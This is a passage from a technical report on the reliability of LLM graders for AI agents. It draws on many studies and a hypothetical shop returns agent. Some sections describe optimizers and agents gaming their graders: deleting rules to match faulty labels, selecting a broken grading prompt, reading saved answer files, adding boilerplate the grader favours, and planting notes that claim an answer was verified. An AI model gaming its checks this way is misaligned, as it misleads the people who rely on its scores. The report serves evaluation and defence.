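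The LLM graders that agreed most closely with people had a reference answer or specific criteria. The shop has no reference answers for its live requests, but the staff can turn the returns policy and their list of known faults into questions for the grader. For example, they could ask whether the agent confirmed which item the customer meant before refunding one of two similar items. This may help the grader catch wrong-item refunds, since it missed four of the five in the sample when it judged each run as a whole. They could also ask whether the agent explained how to send the item back, since leaving this out is the agent's most common failure.

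If one failed criterion is enough to fail a run, a longer list of criteria makes the grader more likely to fail a good run by mistake. With five criteria and a false-alarm rate of 3% on each, the grader would wrongly fail about 14% of good runs, assuming its mistakes are independent. These false alarms matter more for the returns agent than for the phone agents that Ning and colleagues tested, because 80% of the returns agent's runs are good. The staff should measure the false-alarm rate for whole runs as well as for each criterion.

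The grader also needs to see the evidence its verdict depends on. Ning and colleagues gave theirs a screenshot of every step and a profile of the user's preferences that the agent never sees. Chong and colleagues warn that their grader reads only the record of the run, so it can't detect a database change that silently failed. The returns agent's grader could have the same problem if the refund tool reports success but the payment never goes through. The staff could give the grader the payment log, along with the delivery date, which it needs to check whether a return is within 30 days.

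A grader that lacks evidence may be too strict rather than miss failures. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded student projects without a report of what happened when the code ran. Their average marks were 6 to 48 points out of 100 lower than the teaching assistants', though the missing report may not be the only reason.

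Finally, high agreement with a grader is possible only where people agree among themselves. The shop's two readers had a kappa of 0.75 on whole runs, but that probably combines near-perfect agreement on some questions with frequent disagreement on others. Two careful readers should almost always agree on whether the agent refunded more than the price paid, but they may often disagree on whether its reply was friendly enough. Suppose they agree with each other on refunds in 99% of runs and on friendliness in 75%, while the grader agrees with each of them in 97% and 75%. The grader then agrees with the readers as often as they agree with each other on friendliness, and slightly less often on refunds, but its verdicts on refunds are far more useful. The staff should therefore look at how often people agree on each question, as well as how close the grader comes to that rate.

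## Where LLM graders break

The LLM graders that came closest to matching human graders had specific criteria and the evidence they needed. A grader in daily use may have neither, and its developers may not notice, because a grader that misses failures makes the agent look good.

### An ordering agent whose release gate failed nothing

The company Lumivate runs an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Customers write in English or Mandarin, and the agent must get an explicit confirmation before it places an order. To test the agent, a program generates conversations with five to nine customer messages each. An LLM grader scores every conversation, and a release gate passes or fails it. The gate is an automatic check that can block a new version of the agent.

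*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic checks with people who read the full conversations and tool calls. In one batch, the people found nine recurring failure patterns, of which the checks had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the people confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate had passed every conversation.

These numbers are small, so the first catch rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%, and the second could be as high as 14%. The first batch also seems to consist of 31 of the 100 conversations in the second. Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with the two catches, but the catches probably came from the grader's scores, which the company logs separately.

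So little got through because the grader's rubric had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalization. The grader could also note a suspected bug, and the logs contain such notes for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or the confirmation. The rubric had no category for either, so the grader filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice.

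The gate then did not use the scores. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent hadn't replied.

A better model wouldn't have fixed this. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting low scores block a release, but they didn't test either change. Letting every note block a release could cause too many false alarms. Two people independently labelled 80 of the generated conversations, and at least one of them found defects in 16 (20%). The grader had written notes on 57% of the 220 it graded. The samples may differ and people miss defects too, but many of the notes were probably wrong.

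### Defects that take several turns to see

Half of the 30 failure patterns that people confirmed belonged to no category in the rubric. The grader also did worse when it had to compare several turns. The ratings in this table are the researchers' own judgments, not measured rates:

| Defect | What the grader has to read | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a statistic | One reply | Medium |
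| The agent replies in the wrong language | One reply | Medium |
| The agent quotes the wrong total | The reply and the cart data | Low |
| The agent gets the contents of the cart wrong | Several turns | Low |
| The agent orders without a confirmation, or ignores one | Several turns | Very low |
| The agent loses track of which order the customer is confirming | The whole conversation | Almost none |

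In one test, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then confirms the order. A grader judging the last step has to check that the agent placed the order it had proposed three messages earlier, at the same price. In another test, the customer mentions a dairy allergy while confirming, so the grader has to know whether anything in the cart contains milk. The returns agent's double refund is the same kind of fault, because each refund looks correct by itself.

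The study covers one company's agent, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The test program also favours difficult conversations, so the checks might catch a larger share of defects in real conversations. The explanation is better supported than the catch rates because it comes directly from the logs.

A gate like this also gives no basis for estimating the failure rate. If a grader's error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the share of runs it flags:

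true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the shop's grader, this gives (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is the correct rate. For a gate that never flags anything, all three numbers are zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

### Strict and lenient graders of web agents

The first independent tests of graders on agent runs used web agents. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs and recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. The paper also found that rule-based grading programs tend to report too few successes.

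Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current graders on 292 of these runs, of which 92 were successful. Some of the graders were decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability and write out no reasoning. Subramanian reports how well the graders recognized successes. Converted to failures, the results look like this:

| Grader | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
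|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.0% | 65.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 97.0% | 45.7% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.0% | 34.8% | 85.3% |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 78.5% | 12.0% | 93.5% |
| Kev-4B with a stricter threshold | 97.0% | 70.7% | 74.9% |

The larger models caught nearly every failure but also flagged a third to two thirds of the good runs. Kev-4B missed more failures but flagged fewer good runs. With a stricter threshold, it caught as many failures as Opus but raised many more false alarms, so Opus is better at telling good runs from bad ones. A developer can change how strict a grader is by moving its threshold, but this doesn't make the grader better at telling the two apart.

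At Haiku's rates, the shop's grader would flag 392 of the week's 400 failures, along with about 1,040 good runs. At Kev-4B's original rates, it would flag only about 190 good runs but would also flag fewer failures, catching 314 and missing 86.

Missing evidence may explain some of the graders' strictness. They received no screenshots, and Subramanian shortened both the agent's reasoning and the final web page.

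The four general-purpose models were much worse at detecting side effects than needless repetition. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 27–34% for side effects and 84–90% for repetition. The side-effect scores are rough because only 19 runs had side effects, but they are worrying for the shop because a second refund is a side effect.

### Phone agents and the choice of grading model

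Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested graders on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. Between two and four people labelled each run, and pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time. Six grading methods, each tried with five models, had accuracies from 76.4% to 90.9%. Accuracy was measured against labels that people had corrected through discussion, while the 88.4% measures agreement between individual labellers, so the best grader didn't necessarily beat a person.

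Similar accuracies can hide opposite faults. These are the rates for detecting failures, calculated from the published scores:

| What the grader sees | Model | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots, with the agent's taps marked | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 2% |
| The same | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 4% |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 22% |
| The last screenshot and a list of what is on screen | GPT-5-mini | 93% | 38% |
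| Up to 48 screenshots, with a simple prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 4% |

The first three rows use the same method, so a team that changes only the grading model could see its reported failure rate jump without any change in the agent. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods had judged wrongly. Qwen often passed runs that ignored a condition, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or that completed only part of the task. GPT-5-mini more often marked good runs as failures. It tended to rely on the last screenshot and miss that the agent had finished the task earlier.

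### Impossible subgoals in OSWorld-Pro

A failure can also be the fault of the task or the tools, and graders are poor at recognizing this. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For each step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether it was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The scores below average the F1 for "yes" and "no" answers, so the rarer answer counts equally:

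| Question | A second person | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is this step for? | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 67.8 | 94.3 |

With enough reasoning, the grader came close to a person at recognizing completed subgoals, but it got worse at recognizing impossible ones. People answered "not feasible" 15.3% of the time, while the grader did so 9.7% of the time without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Feasibility is partly a matter of judgment, since a missing menu option may just be hidden in a submenu, but people still agreed with each other about it far more often than the grader agreed with them. The researchers could test only GPT-5.6 models, because other models couldn't accept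 hundreds of screenshots in one request.

The returns agent's date-format failures are of this kind. A grader that assumes the refund was possible would blame the agent.

### One harsh instruction

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had LLMs grade a computer vision exam. Two people had already marked each of the 570 students' exams out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. The marks from the best set-up, which used Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two people's marks by 1.64 points.

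As in the ClawTrack study, comparing a grader with an average of people's marks favours the grader. A fairer test treats the model as a third marker:

d = ½(|m − a| + |m − b|) − |a − b|

Here m is the model's mark, and a and b are the people's. If the people give 28 and 31 and the model gives 29, d is ½(1 + 2) − 3 = −1.5. Gemini 3 Flash still averaged −0.54, which means that on average it disagreed with the people less than they disagreed with each other.

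The researchers then added a short "strict grader" preamble to the prompt, instructing the model to be harsh, to give flawed work the lowest defensible mark, and to give no partial credit for tasks that don't run correctly. With this preamble, 14 of 17 open models had an average error of at least 8 points. Three of those effectively stopped grading, giving students an average of 0.56 points or less.

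Removing the two sentences about withholding credit changed the error by less than two points in three models tested, so the harsh tone wasn't the main problem. Some models also listed partial credit in their written explanations but gave a score of 0. As with the ordering agent, anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed what the grader had written.

The preamble hurt closed models less, but it still raised GPT-5.5's error from 2.43 to 4.43 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On a second exam, it made ten open models worse and seven better. The seven had been marking too generously, so the added harshness partly corrected their marks. A prompt that works on one task may therefore fail on another.

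Light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, largely fixed the problem. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 answers that people had marked. On students whose answers were not used in training, the average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. After fine-tuning, harsh preambles increased the error by at most 0.32.

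Training on one exam helped less on the other, so a team needs labels from its own task. About 1,500 examples were enough for the first exam alone, but the shop's staff would need more than seven weeks to label that many at 200 runs a week.

### Conventions that nobody wrote down

People who grade together often share habits that never make it into the rubric. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared an OpenAI model, o3-mini, with teaching assistants on 30 submissions in a course that requires proofs. The problem had five parts, and the graders chose a rubric level for the quality of each solution:

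| Part | Model and graduate assistant agree | Graduate and undergraduate assistants agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 97% |
| B | 73% | 100% |
| C | 63% | 73% |
| D | 67% | 70% |
| E | 33% | 93% |

The model agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time overall, but agreement varied by part. On part D, the model agreed with the graduate about as often as the undergraduate did. On part E, it matched the graduate on only 10 of 30 submissions, while the undergraduate matched on 28.

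The model often found real mistakes but judged them more severely than people did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and for solving the problem differently from the instructor. A reference answer can therefore mislead a grader when several approaches are valid. The study used one problem, one course and an older model, but the gap on part E is too large to be due to chance.

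The shop's staff may have similar habits, such as accepting a return one day late from a regular customer. If the rubric doesn't mention this, the grader will fail the agent for doing what the staff would have done.

### Order, length and attempts to please the grader

Graders can also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. Subramanian measured several of these biases by asking graders to choose the better of two answers:

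| Test | Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice changes when the answers swap places | 43% | 29% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Accuracy lost when the worse answer is the more elaborate one, not the better one | – | 19 points | 11 points | – | – |
| Choice changes when the worse answer cites an invented book | – | 31% | 33% | 29% | 31% |
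| Choice changes when the better answer sounds angry | – | 69% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Correct choice reverses when the wrong answer includes a note to the grader | 77% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |

The strongest reasoning graders show almost no order bias. The figures behind this compare different kinds of model from the same year, so they don't directly show a change over time. But earlier research cited in *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found that order could change an answer's win rate by up to 25 points, so the best graders have probably improved.

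Making the worse answer longer changed only 3–6% of the four larger models' choices, but more elaborate answers still misled both models tested with them. A reference answer can nearly remove this effect. Elaborate answers lowered the accuracy of the decision model Jev by 12.9 points, but by only 0.1 points when it just had to check whether the final answer matched a reference.

Invented citations and tone remain problems even for strong LLM graders. Tone should have had little effect on the grades, because the instructions told the graders to put correctness first and two models had checked that nearly all the rewrites kept the same content. In practice, though, a shop might reasonably prefer a calm reply to an angry one.

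Some wrong answers included a note to the grader claiming that the answer had been verified as correct. These notes very rarely fooled the larger models, but they reversed between 0% and 49% of decision models' correct choices, depending on the model. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the wrong answers contained the note, so it seems to have counted the note against them. It might also penalize a good answer that innocently mentions having been checked.

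Neither Subramanian nor KC measured own-model preference, a grader's tendency to favour answers from its own model family. Chauhan and colleagues found almost no sign of it in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their grader had reference answers, which leave less room for favouritism. When an LLM grades whole agent runs, checking a sample with a grader from another family is safer.

### Weaker languages

A grader that works well in English may be unreliable in another language. KC tested this by damaging good answers, for example by removing sentences or changing numbers, and asking a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose between the original and the damaged version:

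| Language | Chose the original | Same choice after swapping the order | Preferred a version padded with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

In Swahili, the grader changed its choice more than half the time when the answers swapped places. The test used only ten original answers per language and one small model, so larger models may do much better. The comparison with Hindi and Arabic is also uncertain because one type of damage removes capitalized words, and the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. English and Swahili both use capitals, so the gap between them is more reliable.

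If the shop's customers write in several languages, its staff should label a separate sample in each, because an overall agreement figure would mostly reflect the most common language.

### Signs of trouble and how to check them

The shop's staff can test for most of these problems with runs they have already labelled:

| Condition | Sign of trouble | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric has no category for a fault | The grader's notes describe problems that its scores don't reflect | Read the notes on a sample of passed runs |
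| The release gate ignores the grader | The gate fails only crashes | Send a known bad run through the whole release process |
| The fault spans several steps | Customers complain about runs that passed | Plant the fault in good runs, as Mohammadi did, and compare the verdicts with those on the originals |
| The grader sees too little of the run | It fails many good runs | Regrade a sample with the full record |
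| The threshold is wrong, or the grading model has changed | The share of flagged runs jumps or differs greatly from people's failure rate | Recalculate recall and the false-alarm rate on the random sample |
| The task was impossible | The grader blames the agent for tool errors | Include runs with a known broken tool |
| The prompt tells the grader to be harsh | Failures or zero scores suddenly increase | Grade the same runs with a neutral prompt |
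| People follow unwritten conventions | Agreement is high on some criteria and low on others | Compare agreement for each criterion, then ask people to explain the disagreements |
| The grader is comparing two answers | The answer in one position wins too often | Swap the answers and count how many choices change |
| The grader favours style over substance | Long or citation-filled replies pass more often | Add padding or an invented source to bad replies |
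| A reply contains text aimed at the grader | Replies claim that someone has verified them | Add such a claim to both good and bad replies |
| The grader and the agent use the same model family | The agent's scores drop under a different grader | Compare both graders with human labels |
| Customers use several languages | The failure rate differs sharply between languages | Measure recall and false alarms for each language |

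## What happens when an agent is improved against a flawed grader

A grader can make many mistakes and still be good enough for a report that compares systems. In *ScaleEvals* (2026), a model graded runs by five robot-control systems, and people then checked 525 of its verdicts. The grader was too lenient with all five systems but ranked them in the same order as people did.

A grader's mistakes matter more when its scores are used to improve an agent. An optimizer tries many changes and keeps those that raise the score, including changes that only exploit the grader's mistakes. Random mistakes hide some real gains, so the optimizer needs more runs to find them. But if the grader makes the same mistake every time, the agent can learn to do what the grader wrongly rewards, as though it were part of the task.

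Programs used as graders have this problem too. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that the tests used to train coding models accept the same wrong programs every time. GEPA-Curator skips tasks with inconsistent verdicts, but that wouldn't help here, because a grader that always passes the same failure looks reliable.

### How a failure type can disappear from view

The shop's grader passes 25% of real failures. In the sample of 200 runs, it missed four of the five wrong-item refunds but only six of the other 35 failures. At those rates, which are rough because the sample is small, it would flag only 10 of the week's 50 wrong-item refunds, along with 290 other failures and 160 good runs. Wrong-item refunds, the fault that costs the shop the most, would make up about 2% of the flagged runs, so an optimizer that learns from those runs would rarely encounter one.

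The grader would also give the wrong answer when the optimizer compares prompts. Suppose one revision tells the agent to ask which item the customer means, which prevents 40 wrong-item refunds a week. Another tells it to explain how to send the item back, which prevents 20 of the failures to do so. The table shows how many of 2,000 runs the grader would flag on average, depending on which failures it misses:

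| Prompt | Real failures | Flagged if the grader misses 25% of every type | Flagged if it misses 80% of wrong-item refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 400 | 460 | 460 |
| Ask which item | 360 | 434 | 456 |
| Explain how to send it back | 380 | 447 | 445 |

If the misses are spread evenly, the optimizer correctly chooses the question. If they are concentrated on wrong-item refunds, it chooses the explanation, which saves £20 a week instead of £320. The grader's overall recall and false-alarm rate on the current prompt are the same in both cases, so the staff couldn't detect the problem from those figures. If the grader also failed just five more good runs a week because it marked the question as a needless delay, the better prompt would score worse than the current one.

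Misses are likely to cluster like this when the grader has no reference answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that such a grader's ability to judge an answer is limited by its own ability to solve the task. For example, a grader that wouldn't have noticed the second blue jumper can't tell that the agent refunded the wrong one.

### Better graders produced better phone agents

Wang and colleagues, who tested graders on runs by phone agents, also tested how the choice of grader affects training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the easy tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android phone tasks, using reinforcement learning. Only the source of the pass/fail reward changed. A rule-based checker then measured the agents' success rates, shown here for the best point in training and averaged over three random seeds:

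| Source of the reward | Accuracy of its verdicts | Agent's success, easy tasks | Agent's success, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Part of the checker's lead comes from the design of the test. The same checker supplied the reward and measured the result, so an agent could benefit from learning the checker's quirks. But among the three LLM graders, the most accurate one also produced the best agent.

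GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate graders but made different mistakes. When GPT-5.2 passed a run, the agent had actually succeeded 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2's grades was also better, which fits the idea that false passes are especially harmful in training because they reward wrong behaviour. However, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so Wang and colleagues call this result suggestive.

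A grader that is good for training may not be the best one for reporting. Across 30 combinations of grading method and model, a grader's precision (the share of runs it passed that had really succeeded) did not predict how well it ranked agents, with a correlation of 0.00. Its F1 score predicted this strongly, with a correlation of 0.90.

### Bad skills that the agent never retires

Some agents write their own skills after failures and add a relevant one to the prompt for each new task. Some of these skills make the agent worse, so the agent has to remove them. According to *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), a defective skill can also spread its mistakes, because the agent refers to it when writing later skills.

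Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, use a simple rule for removal. Once the agent has used a skill at least 100 times, a program computes

contribution = (successes − failures) / uses

and retires the skill if the result is −0.10 or lower. This means that a skill goes if the agent succeeds with it at most 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule, together with a limit on the number of skills, keeps expected performance from falling more than a fixed margin below that of an agent with no skills. The proof assumes that the grader's errors don't bias the estimate.

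In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They took a program that always gives the same verdict on the same work and deliberately changed some of its verdicts, so that they could attribute any effect to those changes. They tested mainly on report writing and checked the result on code generation. Retirement still worked when the errors went equally in both directions. But when false passes exceeded a sharp threshold, retirement stopped working, and no amount of extra data restored it.

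Ratchet's rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent succeeds with a skill in a share q of its uses, while the grader passes a share m of the failures and fails a share f of the successes. The success rate that the program records is

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m

and it retires the skill if this is at most 0.45. Solving for q gives the skills that each grader would remove:

| Grader | The agent retires skills with a true success rate of |
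|---|---|
| No errors | 45% or less |
| Fails 25% of successes and passes 25% of failures | 40% or less |
| Fails 25% of successes | 60% or less |
| Passes 25% of failures | 27% or less |
| Passes 50% of failures | none |
| The shop's grader (passes 25% of failures, fails 10% of successes) | 31% or less |

A grader that passes half of all failures records a 50% success rate even for a skill that always fails, so the agent keeps the skill however many times it fails. If a grader is as likely to fail a success as to pass a failure, its errors pull the recorded rate towards 50% but not past it, so a very bad skill still looks bad.

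False failures instead remove useful skills, which can also hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues made Ratchet retire skills whose contribution was zero or lower after only 20 uses, a gain of 32.8 points on hard programming tasks became a loss of 1.9. Even the normal rule can remove useful skills, because it doesn't compare the agent's results with and without the skill. The agent solved about 26% of the programming tasks without any skills, so the rule could retire a skill that raised this to 40%.

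In the *Blind Curator* experiments, disabling retirement lowered the quality of the agent's work only where the false passes also left the agent with too few failures to write new skills from. Ratchet writes a skill only when it finds at least three failures of the same kind in its last six rounds. If each round covered 200 of the shop's runs, a perfect grader would flag about five wrong-item refunds in the first round. The shop's grader would flag about one per round, so the agent would typically need three or more rounds before it wrote a skill to prevent them.

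Elsewhere, quality held steady, and the average score did not reveal that retirement had stopped. The number of skills removed can also be misleading. Ratchet keeps at most 50 skills and drops the one with the lowest contribution to make room for a new one, so skills are still removed even when the agent no longer retires any for failing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the grader on planted defects to detect the problem beforehand. The shop's staff should test each type of fault separately. Their grader's overall false-pass rate is 25%, below the 45% at which Ratchet's rule would keep a skill that always fails. But its false-pass rate on wrong-item refunds is about 80%, so a skill that always made the agent refund the wrong item would appear to succeed about 80% of the time.

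Some graders have much lower false-acceptance rates. *EvoSpatial* (2026) also uses an LLM grader to manage skills, and its grader accepted 8% of unsupported applications and agreed with people on 85.3% of cases overall.

Under a different retirement rule, false passes can remove good skills instead of protecting bad ones. *Beyond Gain* (2026) proposes retiring a skill once the model scores at least 0.8 without it, so false passes can lift the score past the threshold while the model still needs the skill. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 99 items near that threshold, it found 9% of the original grader's full marks lacked support. These marks raised scores near the threshold by about 0.1.

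### A wrong label and a broken prompt

Errors in the labels and software around a grader can mislead an optimizer as badly as errors in the grader itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of running prompt optimizers for contract review and code assessment.

In one case, a program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. When the agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the grader followed the wrong label and marked the report as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the job.

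In another case, an optimizer rewrote the prompt of an LLM grader that rated code from 1 to 5. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the grader then wrote text without ratings. The program that extracted the ratings silently filled in a 3 wherever it found none. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to them than the original grader's frequent 4s and 5s. The selection program chose the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

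A better grading model wouldn't have prevented either failure. In a third case, the optimizer did exploit an LLM grader's judgment. The grader was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms, so the optimizer instructed the agent to start every explanation with a standard introduction containing them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

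### What Wahi's safeguards catch and miss

Wahi now uses an optimizer with several fixed safeguards:

- The agent has no access to files. Earlier agents had found the correct answers in saved results and scored 100% on a test where they scored 68.1% without access.
- Separate models diagnose the failures, draft a change and review it, but none of them can apply it.
- A program rejects a change that adds more than one example, normally also one with more than two edits, and any that tells the agent to use tools or breaks the output format. The reviewing model can't overrule these rejections.
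- In tests with at least 20 tasks, the models that propose and review changes never see the held-out tasks.
- Some tests include a task that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

After applying a change, the system reruns the training tasks and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

In about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals, but this number overstates how much harm the safeguards prevented. One of the 13 was the placeholder prompt, which the selection program had accepted. Two others were rejected because the models' instructions allowed three examples per change while the checking program allowed only one.

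The six reversals are better evidence. In each case, the reviewing model had approved a change, but the rerun showed that the change lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer reads the proposed change and the failures it is meant to fix, but it doesn't see how the agent behaves with the change.

A rerun can't catch a wrong label, however. Deleting the tax rules brought the agent closer to the labels, so the pass rate would have gone up. Held-out tasks wouldn't help either if the same faulty program had labelled them. Someone who knows the work needs to review any rule the optimizer removes and read the cases that led to its removal.

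The optimizer can also learn to satisfy the reviewer. Its drafting model gets up to three attempts at a change and keeps a record of the reviewer's objections, so a third draft that is accepted may improve the agent or may only be more convincing to the reviewer.

Wahi leaves the comparison with another optimizer to a companion paper. Most of the tests contained fewer than 20 tasks. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training tasks and 10.5 points on the held-out ones, but the held-out gain was only two tasks out of 19.

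### Can ten reference items keep a grader honest?

If nobody has a reliable grader, another option is to improve the grader and the agent together. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a grader from small detectors, each for a particular defect. A program searches for combinations of detectors that agree with ten reference items, and also uses consensus on unlabelled outputs. The researchers check the result against a reference set that the search never uses. Meanwhile, the agent writes, revises and retires skills according to the grader's scores.

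The tests covered programming, database queries and report writing. When improved against a flawed grader, the agent gained 88% to 110% as much on held-out tasks as it did with correct answers or the best available rubric. Figures above 100% may be due to chance or a weak rubric.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the grader to the reference items, the grader turned into a detector that no longer measured anything useful. Even with the reference items, the agent's skills began to exploit the rubric for reports, which an independent judge caught. After the researchers added a detector to fix this, a judge compared the new reports with those from before the agent had the skills, and preferred the new ones in 77% of the pairs where it picked a winner.

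Ten items are too few to show that a grader is accurate. A grader that gets ten randomly chosen items right could still have an error rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Searching through many graders makes this problem worse. A grader that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten pass/fail labels, but if a program tries 1,000 such graders, there is a 62% chance that at least one will match them all. Real detectors don't guess at random, but the search can still select a combination that matches the labels by luck, which is why the separate reference set is important.

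Wahi also got discouraging results with a slightly larger set. A grading prompt tuned on 15 code directories gave exactly the same score as people on 80% of them, but matched only 51.9% of the labels on the full set of 54. Most of the additional labels came from a model, which may explain part of the drop.

Ten random runs from the shop would have only a 22% chance of including a wrong-item refund and a 2% chance of including a double refund. The staff could instead choose ten runs that cover the most costly faults, which would make the optimizer less likely to ignore those faults completely. They would still need their random sample of 200 labelled runs to measure how often the finished grader is wrong.

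## Dividing the grading between models and people

The shop's staff can read only 300 of the week's 2,000 runs, so programs and an LLM grader have to judge most of the rest. The staff can apply Anthropic's order of preference (programs first, then LLM graders, then people) to each question about a run, as long as they use the LLM grader only for criteria on which it has tested well.

| Question about a run | First choice | Reason |
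|---|---|---|
| Did total refunds exceed the price paid? | Program | Both figures are in the payment log |
| Did the refund tool reject the date format? | Program | The error message is always the same |
| Did the reply explain how to send the item back? | LLM grader | The criterion is concrete |
| Did the agent confirm which of two similar items the customer meant? | LLM grader, once it passes a test on planted faults | It missed four of five wrong-item refunds in the sample |
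| Should the agent have accepted a return one day late from a regular customer? | Person | The rule isn't written down |
| Did something go wrong that nobody has seen before? | Person | No rule or criterion covers it yet |

The two programs would find about 84 of the week's 400 failures without anyone reading a run. Even where a program works, it can't do all the grading, because a check of the end state doesn't show where the agent went wrong, as Zhang and colleagues note in their study of the ordering agent.

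Using a program to check for the easy failures also lowers the grader's recall. The grader caught all eight date-format failures in the sample of 200, so its recall is 75% on all 40 failures but 22 / 32 = 69% on the other 32. The calculations below include the date-format failures, to match the original test.

### Correcting the grader's total

If a share p of runs fail, the grader's flag rate is p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

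p = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Suppose the shop's grader flags 28% of runs one week. With a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the real failure rate is (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10), or about 28%. The correction changes almost nothing because the misses and false alarms cancel out. If the grader flagged 15% of runs, the real rate would be only about 8%.

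The estimate is less certain than it looks, because the staff measured recall on only 40 failures. The failure rate that week is 36% if recall is really 60%, and 24% if recall is 86%. Uncertainty about false alarms matters as much, since the estimate falls from 32% to 20% as the false-alarm rate rises from 6% to 16%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in both the human-labelled sample and the runs being graded.

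Changes from week to week are easier to estimate. If recall and the false-alarm rate were the same in both weeks, a rise in the flag rate from 23% to 28% means that the real failure rate rose by 7 to 10 points, depending on where recall falls within its range.

The formula can't estimate the failure rate from a grader that never flags anything, like the ordering agent's release gate, because its verdicts are the same whether the agent fails rarely or often. If the shop's grader suddenly flagged nothing, the formula would combine that result with the grader's old error rates and give a failure rate of −15%, which is impossible and shows that something has broken. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when the share of pairs that GPT-5.4 classifies as similar is below its false-alarm rate of 3.2%. That is reasonable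 when a small negative estimate comes from chance, but the shop would end up reporting no failures when its grader had broken.

### Reusing error rates on a different agent

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is attractive mainly because staff can reuse old error rates without labelling new runs. Reusing them is risky when comparing two agents, because the grader may judge one more accurately than the other.

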